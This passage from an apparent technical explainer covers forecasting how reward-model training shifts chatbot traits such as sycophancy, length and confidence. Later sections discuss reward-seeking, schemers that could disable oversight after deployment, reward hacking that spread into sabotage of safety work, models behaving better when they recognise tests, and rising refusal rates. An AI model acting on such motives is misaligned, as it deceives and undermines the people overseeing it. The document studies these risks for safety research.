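The language models in these tests have between half a billion and 8 billion parameters. Researchers do not appear to have published any case where they forecast a trait that the reward did not target before a frontier-scale training run, then compared the forecast with the result.

The closest evidence from deployed models is retrospective. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* investigates why ChatGPT mentioned goblins more often with successive releases. The "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as everywhere else. Investigators compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs containing those words higher in 76.2 per cent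 of the datasets they examined.

This is the same within-prompt comparison that gives the sign of total pressure. Anyone with the rewards could have made it before the habit spread, but only if they had thought to check for goblins. The figure gives the direction of the advantage in each dataset but not its size, so it can't be used to forecast how common the word would become.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model with 501 billion parameters, gives some reasons for caution about applying small-scale results to larger models. The company prepared two starting models that scored the same in its test of conversational quality, but one improved much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe. Measuring only the starting level would have missed this difference. It is unclear whether the spread of the models' responses or the covariance with reward would have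 revealed it.

Training on one kind of task also had side effects on another. Reflection AI included tasks in which the model had to ask a simulated user for missing information, and noticed only after training that it had begun to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. Human raters' priorities also changed. When judging early versions of the model, they gave the most weight to how fully a response covered the request, but with stronger versions they gave less weight to that and more to staying on the point. This shift resembles the drift that limited the selection loop's forecasts.

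### Checking an estimate before relying on it

A team can test its own estimates for much less than the cost of a full training run. A forecast is of little use if the team writes it after learning the result.

1. Set aside several hundred prompts that neither the estimates nor the training will use.
2. On other prompts from the training mixture, sample the current policy's natural replies and estimate each trait's covariance with reward. Include a few traits that should not move.
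3. Write down the expected direction and size of each change, with an 80 per cent interval. Decide now which runs to exclude, for example those in which length grows out of control.
4. Run best-of-N on the held-out prompts. This tests the reward, the trait scores and the choice of prompts without any training.
5. Carry out a short training run with at least three random seeds. Alongside it, train on a placebo reward model or on random rewards, and save the checkpoints.
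6. Measure every trait on the held-out prompts before and after, and compare the results with the written forecasts.

The measurements have to be precise enough to detect the change. With 500 held-out prompts and eight replies to each, a rise in agreement from 20 to 24 per cent has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, ignoring differences between prompts. With 100 prompts and two replies to each, the standard error is about 4 points, as large as the change.

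When checking whether the estimates predicted the sign of each change, the team should count only traits whose forecast interval excludes zero. With ten such traits, random guessing would get every sign right about once in a thousand attempts. But traits such as length and headers tend to move together, so ten traits may amount to only three or four independent tests.

A regression of the observed changes on the forecasts tests whether the forecasts are the right size. A slope of 0.25 for every trait suggests that the assumed β was four times too large, and the team can correct it and test the new value on another run. If the slope is near 1 for some traits and negative for others, no value of β will correct the forecasts. The forecasts should also have a smaller average error than a prediction of no change.

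Checking calibration takes the most data. If 20 independent 80 per cent intervals are well calibrated, anywhere from 13 to 19 of them could easily contain the observed value. If only eight do, the intervals are too narrow, perhaps because they allow for sampling error but not for drift in the reward's correlation with the trait.

When a forecast fails, accounting on the saved checkpoints helps explain why. If the covariance between ω and the trait reproduces the measured change, the scoring and sampling are probably sound, and the fault lies in the step from reward to probabilities. The team should then check β, the mixture of training prompts, and the parameters shared between prompts. If it doesn't, the team should first check the trait scores, the sampling settings and the effective sample size.

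## Strong optimisation, missing behaviours and new situations

A covariance estimated accurately on the starting policy can still lead to a wrong forecast. Strong optimisation puts most weight on a few very high-scoring responses that barely affect the average over the starting policy's responses. Training can also make a behaviour more common even if it was too rare to appear in the sample. And when people use the model for tasks outside its training, what it does may depend on why it learned the rewarded behaviour, which a covariance doesn't measure.

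### When rare high rewards reverse the push

Suppose the chatbot agrees with a user's mistake in 20 per cent of its replies and corrects it in the rest. Every correcting reply earns 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies earn 0, but one in ten earns 5, perhaps because the reward model overrates one kind of flattery. Agreeing replies average 0.5, half a point less than correcting replies. The covariance between agreement and reward is −0.08, so weak training will reduce agreement.

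Under stronger training, the outcome depends on the average of exp(βr) in each group, as Shapira and colleagues show for any yes-or-no trait. Agreement ends above its starting level if this average is larger for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. In the example, the averages are:

- agreeing replies: 0.9 + 0.1·exp(5β)
- correcting replies: exp(β)

| β | Agreement, linear forecast | Agreement, exact |
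|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18.4% | 19.3% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 24.3% |
| 1 | 12% | 59% |
| 2 | 4% | 99% |

Agreement falls to its lowest point, 19.3 per cent, at β of about 0.16 and returns to 20 per cent by about 0.3. It rises again because even mild training favours the agreeing replies that earn 5 over those that earn 0, which raises the average reward for agreement. By β = 0.2 that average is 1.16, already more than correcting replies earn. At β = 1, the agreeing replies that earn 5 make up 56 per cent of all replies, up from 2 per cent at the start.

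The effect reverses more sharply with best-of-N. Showing users the best of four replies cuts agreement to 8 per cent, but showing the best of 16 raises it to 28 per cent, and the best of 64 to 73 per cent. A team that tested only small values of N would conclude that the reward model discourages agreement. Shapira and colleagues constructed the opposite case, in which agreement has the higher average reward but strong optimisation favours corrections, because a few corrections are rewarded very highly. They also plotted the rewards for three randomly chosen questions and found that the distributions were skewed to varying degrees, so unequal tails do occur in real reward models.

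The analyst can look for a reversal before training by computing both averages over a range of β from replies already scored. If the two curves cross at a β that the run might reach, the gap in average reward is a poor guide to the final direction. The analyst can also delete the highest-scoring 2 per cent of replies and repeat the forecast. Here that lowers the forecast at β = 1 from 59 per cent to 8 per cent, so a few replies determine the result, and they are worth reading. Both checks need a large sample, because a sample of 50 replies has about a 36 per cent chance of including none of the 5-point ones.

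A push can also change direction without any extreme scores. The covariance between reward and producing one response is that response's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. A mediocre response that earns 0.5 therefore gains probability while the average is 0.2 and loses it once the average passes 0.5. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that this can slow training. If the reward model gives a bad response a middling score, the policy can stall near that response, even though it scores too low to be the final optimum.

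### Why true quality can rise and then fall

We can also treat true quality as a trait and study how training on an imperfect reward changes it. Under the tilt, average quality rises while quality covaries positively with the reward among current responses, and falls once that covariance turns negative. Researchers call this decline *overoptimisation*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large "gold" one. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that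 the gain in gold reward followed

- best-of-N: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain grows at first and then shrinks as the b term takes over. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With best-of-N, the whole gain has disappeared at twice the peak value of d, which is four times the KL divergence.

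The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they tolerated more optimisation. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Making the policy five times larger left the peak at almost the same KL divergence.

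Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the policy moving towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Ordinary random noise in the reward cannot explain the fall. If the reward were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of every point gained in reward would be a real gain in quality, and quality would never decline. Noise with more frequent extreme values could produce a fall.

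An average over ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to where the peak is. With best-of-N, at least, the analyst can trace the curve in advance, because even the most extreme selections come from the starting policy. This requires a large pool of stored responses and a more trustworthy judge to score them.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, so a KL limit found with one method does not apply to the other. The relationship between the training reward and the gold reward was much more similar between the two methods. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early, since it did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

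Their models were from the GPT-3 generation, but later work has found the same shape of curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the policies' win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

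Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the reward model. They assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If every response were a possible answer to every prompt, the average gain from a policy with KL divergence K could not exceed

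σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

Once the KL budget K reaches log(1 + 2M), a larger budget cannot raise this ceiling, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. This threshold is about 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data almost doubles the useful budget but raises the ceiling by only 37 per cent.

The experiments support this slow growth. The team used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest model, log M without the square root explained almost as much, so the exact formula is less certain than the general pattern. The team tested best-of-N and an exponential tilt of stored responses but did not train policies,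 so the results don't include any effects of shared parameters.

During a run, the most useful warning is a fall in the covariance between the training reward and a trusted judge's score. A team could measure this covariance at each checkpoint on a few hundred fresh responses, subtracting each prompt's mean from both scores. If it shrinks towards zero, quality is near its peak, even if the training reward is still climbing steadily.

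### Errors with heavy tails

Developers often use a KL penalty to limit the damage from a flawed reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For such rewards, the average of exp(βr) is infinite at every positive β, so the exponential tilt does not exist.

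Suppose a flaw gives one meaningless reply a reward of 1,000, and the starting policy produces that reply once in a million times. Raising its frequency to one in a hundred adds 10 points to the average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If another reply has a reward of a million and a starting probability of one in a trillion, raising its frequency to one in 100,000 adds the same 10 points at a KL divergence of about 0.00015. In both cases, nearly all replies stay the same, so users gain nothing. If the probability of high rewards instead fell exponentially, a reply with a reward of 1,000 might have a starting probability of exp(−1,000), and raising its frequency to one in a hundred would require a KL divergence of about 10.

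The theorem shows that such policies exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises quality without limit. They doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and the declines that Gao and colleagues measured suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

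Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in the two public reward models they tested. One model's scores on 16,000 texts generated by a chat model looked roughly normal. The researchers also searched for token strings with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1 per cent of replies would have a KL divergence of 13.35, but it would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Both reward models were small and are now old, so these findings may not hold for the much more elaborate rewards in use today.

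Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on *Rényi divergence*, which penalises large increases in a response's relative probability much more. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average squared probability ratio, taken over the old policy's responses. It is about 4.6 for both of the flawed policies above, including the second, which the KL penalty barely penalised. These penalties kept the training reward closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did, both in experiments with deliberately heavy-tailed rewards and in others where the team used particular tokens to attack the reward. The experiments show that the remedy can work where the problem exists, but not how common the problem is.

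Another approach is to adapt the selection strategy to each prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of the upper tail from the highest rewards among the sampled responses, then chooses between aggressive and cautious selection. This did better than fixed strategies on maths, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. However, the rewards run from 0 to 1, and "heavy-tailed" here means that many responses have rewards near the maximum, so the results don't test the theorem about unbounded rewards.

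### Behaviours missing from the sample

If none of the sampled replies shows a behaviour, its measured covariance with reward is zero, however the reward model would score it. Even after 4,096 independent replies with no instance of the behaviour, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.07 per cent.

Suppose that once in 10,000 replies the chatbot falsely claims to have checked its arithmetic on a calculator, and the reward model gives such replies 2 extra points. A sample of 4,096 replies would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no such claim. At β = 4, training would multiply the odds of the claim by almost 3,000 and put it in 23 per cent of replies. Even at the original rate, a training run that generates a million replies would produce the claim about a hundred times, so training can reinforce a behaviour that the analyst's much smaller sample missed.

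Instructed replies, as in the tests of agreement described earlier, can still show how a missing behaviour would score. The warning sign is a behaviour that never appears naturally but scores much higher than ordinary replies. A rough guess at its natural rate is then enough, because the β at which the behaviour reaches half of all replies depends on the logarithm of that rate. For a 2-point advantage, that β is 4.6 if the behaviour starts at one in 10,000 replies and 6.9 if it starts at one in a million.

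A low score is less reassuring, because the model may get better at the behaviour. An early attempt to cheat a coding test might fail and earn no reward, while a more capable checkpoint might succeed every time. Teams therefore need to repeat the test during training and search new responses for unlisted behaviours.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Reward-seeking* means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. Researchers have seen it appear in training without anyone asking for it. A simple mathematical model treats each response as either reward-seeking or not. In a given *environment*, or type of training task, the average reward is

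p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill)

where p is the share of reward-seeking responses. Each skill is the average reward for that kind of response. Local skill comes from habits that work in this environment, such as knowing the format that a particular test expects. The total pressure on reward-seeking is therefore p(1 − p) times the gap between the two skills.

Training changes p and both skills at the same time. If reward-seeking is rare but works better, it starts to spread, but local skill is also improving. If local skill catches up before reward-seeking becomes common, reward-seeking stays rare. The outcome depends on the initial gap between the two skills, how rare reward-seeking is at the start, and how quickly each skill improves.

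More varied training can favour reward-seeking, the habit of asking what the grader wants, because this habit may help in every environment while local habits may help in only one. With many identical environments, the equations are the same as for a single environment, except that everything that transfers between environments improves faster. Reward-seeking becomes dominant once the number of environments passes a threshold, which is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start.

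A simplified calculation shows how rarity matters. Suppose the temporary advantage in one environment has added 2 to the log-odds of reward-seeking by the time local skill catches up. Suppose also that these gains add up perfectly across environments and that local skills do not transfer at all.

| Environments | Starting at 0.1% | Starting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
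| 4 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 55% |

If reward-seeking starts out a thousand times rarer, it needs seven environments instead of four to reach a majority. In simulations of the full model with up to 10,000 environments, where skills, learning speeds and transfer all varied, the number of environments needed also rose as the starting rate fell.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model treats reward-seeking as all or nothing, adds up transfer between environments linearly, and assumes that local knowledge does not make reward-seeking more effective. It also assumes that reward-seeking has no drawbacks, although reasoning about a grader adds text, which a length penalty might discourage. The model is useful mainly for identifying what to measure. Researchers could build small models in which they control the skill gap and the transfer, then check whether reward-seeking spreads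 as predicted.

A short trial run on a few tasks could show almost no reward-seeking, while the same training recipe could produce a lot of it across hundreds of tasks. It is therefore worth measuring how the rate of reward-seeking changes with the number of environments as well as the number of training steps.

### One behaviour, several motives

Suppose a chatbot now corrects almost every arithmetic mistake because its training rewarded corrections. It might care about accuracy, predict that the grader wants corrections, or have a narrow habit of rechecking sums. The covariance between correcting and reward is the same in each case. But the chatbot's behaviour might differ between the three cases when a user states a mistaken medical belief and nothing suggests that anyone is grading.

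Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out a framework for such cases, the *behavioural selection model*, in December 2025. It concerns cognitive patterns, which are internal processes that influence what a model does, such as motives and habits. A pattern tends to gain influence if the actions it produces during training cause training to strengthen it. Several very different patterns meet this condition:

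- *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, or influence after training, for its own sake.
- *Schemers* pursue the same things as a means to some other long-term goal.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower drives that happened to earn reward, such as pleasing the user or passing the visible tests.

In training, the best-adapted schemer and the best-adapted kludge would behave the same way, including by cheating when cheating is rewarded. After deployment, the schemer might try to disable oversight, while the kludge might just keep flattering users and exploiting familiar kinds of test.

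In this framework, the exponential tilt leaves the relative odds of patterns that earn the same reward unchanged, so the outcome depends on which motives the model was already likely to have. Even a difference in reward may have little effect on these odds. If one motive starts out 100 times as common as another, and the rarer one earns 0.05 points more, the two become equally common only at β of about 92. Without evidence about the starting odds, we can infer little about how likely schemers are from the argument that they would earn high reward.

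Critics have also objected that the framework leaves out reflection. A capable model might reason about its own goals and revise them in ways that no reward directly selected for. One co-author has since accepted the point, writing in a clarification that reflection and deliberation might even be the dominant cause of AI motives. The co-author also expects motives to keep changing after deployment, especially if models gain better memory and communicate more with one another, but still considers the framework useful in the short to medium term.

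### Testing whether a model follows its grader

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, developed a way to separate some of these motives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), they changed what a model believed its grader rewarded and measured whether its behaviour followed. Models may not believe a claim about the grader that is only stated in the prompt, so they fine-tuned the model on synthetic news articles, textbooks and papers written as if the claim were true.

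Their test of coding style works like this:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in code, while another authority prefers ordinary loops.
2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and record how often each uses list comprehensions instead of loops.
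4. Subtract the second copy's rate from the first's. The result is the *grader gap*.

If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the grader gap is 30 percentage points. The opposing authority is essential, since without it the model might use list comprehensions because it inferred that users liked them too, or because the documents mentioned them so often.

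The team applied the test to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gaps were smaller and changed less across checkpoints. It is therefore unlikely that the grader gap grew because later checkpoints are generally better at absorbing the documents.

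The effect also appeared in two tests of honesty. In the first, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. Whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it thought the grader would reward at the late checkpoint than at the early one. The second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

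The researchers checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to exploit flawed rewards raised its gap from 33 to 86 percentage points. The gap moved much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned less from the same kind of training. The test also identified which authority each of three specially trained models favoured on short Python tasks. Because gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points even before this training, the measure seems better suited to comparing versions of one model than to judging a single version.

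A growing grader gap is a warning that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to new situations. In the running example, a team could train one copy of the chatbot on documents in which graders reward corrections and users prefer agreement, and a second copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. If the two copies then corrected mistakes at very different rates, the rate measured in ordinary testing would be a poor guide to what the chatbot does when it does not expect a grade.

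### Spread beyond the training tasks

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which narrow training had broad harmful effects. The models first learned facts about reward hacks, then went through reinforcement learning on tasks whose rewards they could exploit. At about the point when they learned to exploit these rewards, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. An analyst who measured only the pressure towards exploiting those tasks would have missed this wider change.

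Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI found that good behaviour can spread too. They replaced 5 per cent of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with synthetic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They then compared the new model with one trained on the standard mixture using the same computing power. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly worse on three, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

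A stricter test limited the new conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including some unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, where only cheating can succeed, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another control kept the original mix of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, so the gains came from what the researchers rewarded, not from the conversations alone.

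Some of the improvement may come from the new model refusing more often. It refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 per cent for the standard model, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But in cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them, as a reward-seeker would. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used real usage data from OpenAI's products, which should look less like a test. The new model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 percentage points. The smaller gain could mean that part of the improvement depends on the model noticing a test, or that the model had less room to improve on these evaluations.

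## Penalising a trait and finding where the pressure goes

When an estimate shows that training will make an unwanted trait more common, the natural response is to subtract points from the reward whenever the trait appears. The developer then has to choose the size of the penalty and check what else it changes.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

In the running example, let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over replies that agree with the user's mistake, and m₀ the average over replies that correct it. Training raises agreement when m₁ is larger than m₀. Subtracting λ points from every agreeing reply multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ), so the smallest penalty that stops the rise is the one that brings m₁ down to m₀. This gives the formula that Shapira and colleagues derive:

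λ* = max(0, (1/β)·log(m₁/m₀))

If every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1.0 and every correcting reply gets 0.5, λ* is 0.5 at any β. If half of the agreeing replies get 2 and the other half get 0, their average is still 1.0, but λ* is 0.74 at β = 0.5 and 1.33 at β = 4. In the second case, a team that set the penalty to 0.5, the gap in average reward, would end up with 87 per cent agreement at β = 4.

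Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, this penalty produces the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that training would have reached without a penalty. It subtracts the same amount from the reward of every agreeing reply to a prompt, so the relative odds of any two agreeing replies are the same as they would be without the penalty. In the example with uneven rewards at β = 4, agreement stays at 20 per cent, but almost all the agreeing replies are now the kind that earn a reward of 2. If those are the most flattering ones, users will get more flattery even though the rate of agreement hasn't changed.

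The formula gives a separate penalty for each prompt. Shapira and colleagues think this takes too much computation at scale and is unlikely to generalise well to new prompts, so they derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement at its starting level. Suppose that at β = 1 agreeing replies earn 1 point more than correcting ones on half the prompts, and both kinds earn the same on the other half. A single penalty of about 0.57 keeps the average at 20 per cent, but agreement rises to 28 per cent on the first half and falls to 12 per cent on the second.

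The minimal penalty has not been tested in a full training run. Shapira and colleagues point to an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The result supports the general approach, but not the claim that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one would.

Any such penalty also needs a detector that recognises agreement during training. Users often imply their views instead of stating them, and a reply can endorse a view by leaving things out. If the detector misses these cases, the policy can agree without being penalised.

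### How a penalty moves other traits

A penalty on one trait changes the total pressure on every trait that varies with it. If a developer subtracts λ points per unit of trait k, the covariance of another trait j with reward becomes

new S_j = S_j − λ·P_jk

where P_jk is the covariance between the two traits among the policy's responses.

Suppose the reward adds 0.4 points for each standard deviation of length and nothing for confidence. Hedging adds words, so longer replies tend to sound less confident, and the two traits correlate at −0.5. Confidence then has a covariance of 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.20 with reward, and weak training will make the chatbot hedge more. If the developer subtracts 0.6 points per standard deviation of length, the covariance becomes −0.20 − 0.6 × (−0.5) = +0.10. Weak training will now make the chatbot more confident, even though the penalty applies only to length.

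A penalty of 0.4, the regression coefficient of length when confidence is also in the regression, would have brought the covariances of both traits to zero. More generally, setting each trait's penalty to its regression coefficient, g, cancels the total pressure on all the listed traits. This is too drastic if the list includes traits the developer wants, and the cancellation holds only for weak training, since the covariances shift as the policy changes.

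Even the penalty of 0.4 affects confidence. Training at β = 0.5 would have lowered confidence by 0.10 standard deviations without the penalty, but leaves it unchanged with the penalty. This counts as a side effect if the developer compares the result with the policy that the unedited reward would have produced, but not if they compare it with the starting policy.

GRPO can shift pressure even between uncorrelated traits, because it divides the reward by the reward's standard deviation. Suppose length and confidence are uncorrelated, and a reward consists of 0.4 points per standard deviation of length plus 0.3 per standard deviation of confidence. The reward's standard deviation is 0.5, so the pressure on confidence is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If the developer removes the length term, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 and the pressure on confidence rises to 1.

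### A length penalty in practice

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of displacement *reward bias substitution*, where a correction aimed at one bias shifts the optimisation pressure onto other traits. To look for it, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps, using a public 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response and ran each setting with four random seeds. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the largest penalty.

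| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the probability that the model states higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a team that checked only MMLU would have seen shorter replies with no apparent downside.

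Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the levels of the original model, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes. It is less clear that the two changes are connected. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, much more than confidence rose, and shorter replies may have lowered accuracy by giving the model less room to work towards an answer. The experiment covers only one small model and one reward model.

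In the GRPO runs, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users, although the researchers had reason to expect a change in sycophancy as well. They analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post, so a length penalty might have favoured endorsement. A correlation between traits suggests what to monitor, but a correlation found on one set of prompts may not hold on the prompts used in training.

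### Corrections that passed their own checks

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N. One, by Huang and colleagues, estimates a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled all the responses.

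However, best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the results looked quite different. The four newest reward models all ended with negative correlations between reward and length, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five reward models ended with positive correlations, which were larger than before the correction in the four newest models.

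Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on length among replies to the same prompt, but prompts that need long answers tend to earn higher rewards. If the pooled slope is 0.3 points per standard deviation of length, subtracting that length effect from the rewards brings the pooled slope to zero. But it also creates a penalty of 0.3 points per standard deviation within every prompt, where there was no bias to correct. Centring the data by prompt would have avoided this.

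The effects on quality were mixed. Length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates fell below the uncorrected level in two cases and improved in two others, and in one case accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 percentage points. The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction associated with the bias from the reward model's activations, and it still improved results for four of the five reward models. The re-tests therefore show that a near-zero correlation on pooled data is weak evidence about whether a correction works, but not that corrections generally fail.

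Few developers of corrections have published the measurements that would settle the matter. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in preference-based training:

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the re-tests.
- Twelve others reported better quality in the optimised policy's responses, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other unwanted traits.
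- The remaining 13 did not measure the change in quality on those responses at all.

None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's responses, even though a length penalty is likely to affect it. Many of these corrections may have worked well, but their published results can't rule out displacement.

### What can happen after a correction

To classify the outcome, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the edited reward. They check whether true quality rose or fell, and whether the average level of any other unwanted trait changed. A trait counts as unwanted here if true quality does not depend on it once the other listed traits are held fixed.

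| True quality | Other unwanted traits unchanged | Another unwanted trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The GRPO runs with a length penalty fall in the bottom right cell, if TriviaQA accuracy stands for true quality.

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The penalty may be too large, in which case a smaller one will help. Or the penalised trait may be useful, as length is when a question needs a full explanation, and then any reduction in it may lower quality. Testing a quarter, half and three-quarters of the penalty helps to distinguish these causes. If none of these improves on the unedited reward, the penalty's size is probably not the problem.

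The outcome can also depend on which responses the developer used to estimate the correction. In a simulation with a reward that curved upwards in the penalised trait, Lamparth and colleagues moved the centre of the sample down by 1.5 standard deviations and changed nothing else. The estimated slope went from 1.0 to −1.4, so the correction now rewarded the trait instead of penalising it. The result changed from harmful substitution to contaminated success. The wrongly signed correction did better because the trait happened to correlate with true quality, and raising the trait also raised quality.

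### Why an audit on fixed responses is not enough

Developers usually check an edited reward on an *audit distribution*, a fixed set of responses such as a reward-model benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the audit includes the true quality of every response.

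The proof is a small example. Suppose responses have three normally distributed traits: length, confidence and accuracy. The designers care only about accuracy, but the reward is the sum of all three. The traits are uncorrelated in the audit set, and the correction removes the length term. For a reward of this form, the exponential tilt moves each trait's average by exactly β times its covariance with reward under the starting policy. Removing the length term therefore changes average confidence and average accuracy by −β times each trait's covariance with length. The table gives four starting policies at β = 1.

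| Length–confidence correlation | Length–accuracy correlation | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same audit set, reward, correction and true quality for each response, so their audit scores are also the same. Only the starting policy differs, and the audit contains no information about it.

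Confidence falls in the two middle rows. The classification counts any change in another unwanted trait as a displacement, even when the trait becomes less common, which seems too strict. The theorem doesn't depend on this, because reversing the sign of the length–confidence correlation gives the same outcomes with confidence rising by 0.5. A team using these labels should also record the direction of each change.

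The theorem assumes that the audit responses don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and β is known, the analyst can estimate both outcomes without training by weighting each response by exp(βr), once with the original reward and once with the edited one. These estimates are the forecasts described in earlier sections and have the same weakness under strong optimisation.

Audits that compare only rankings also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but doubles the effective β. A correction usually changes how widely the rewards are spread, and it can widen the spread even when it removes a term. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, a trait that adds to the reward correlates negatively with two others that also add to it. Removing its term raises the variance of the reward from 1.25 to 2, so training with the same KL penalty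 would push harder after the correction than before.

Evidence from real training also supports this. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, produced the weakest policy.

### What the trained policy's responses add

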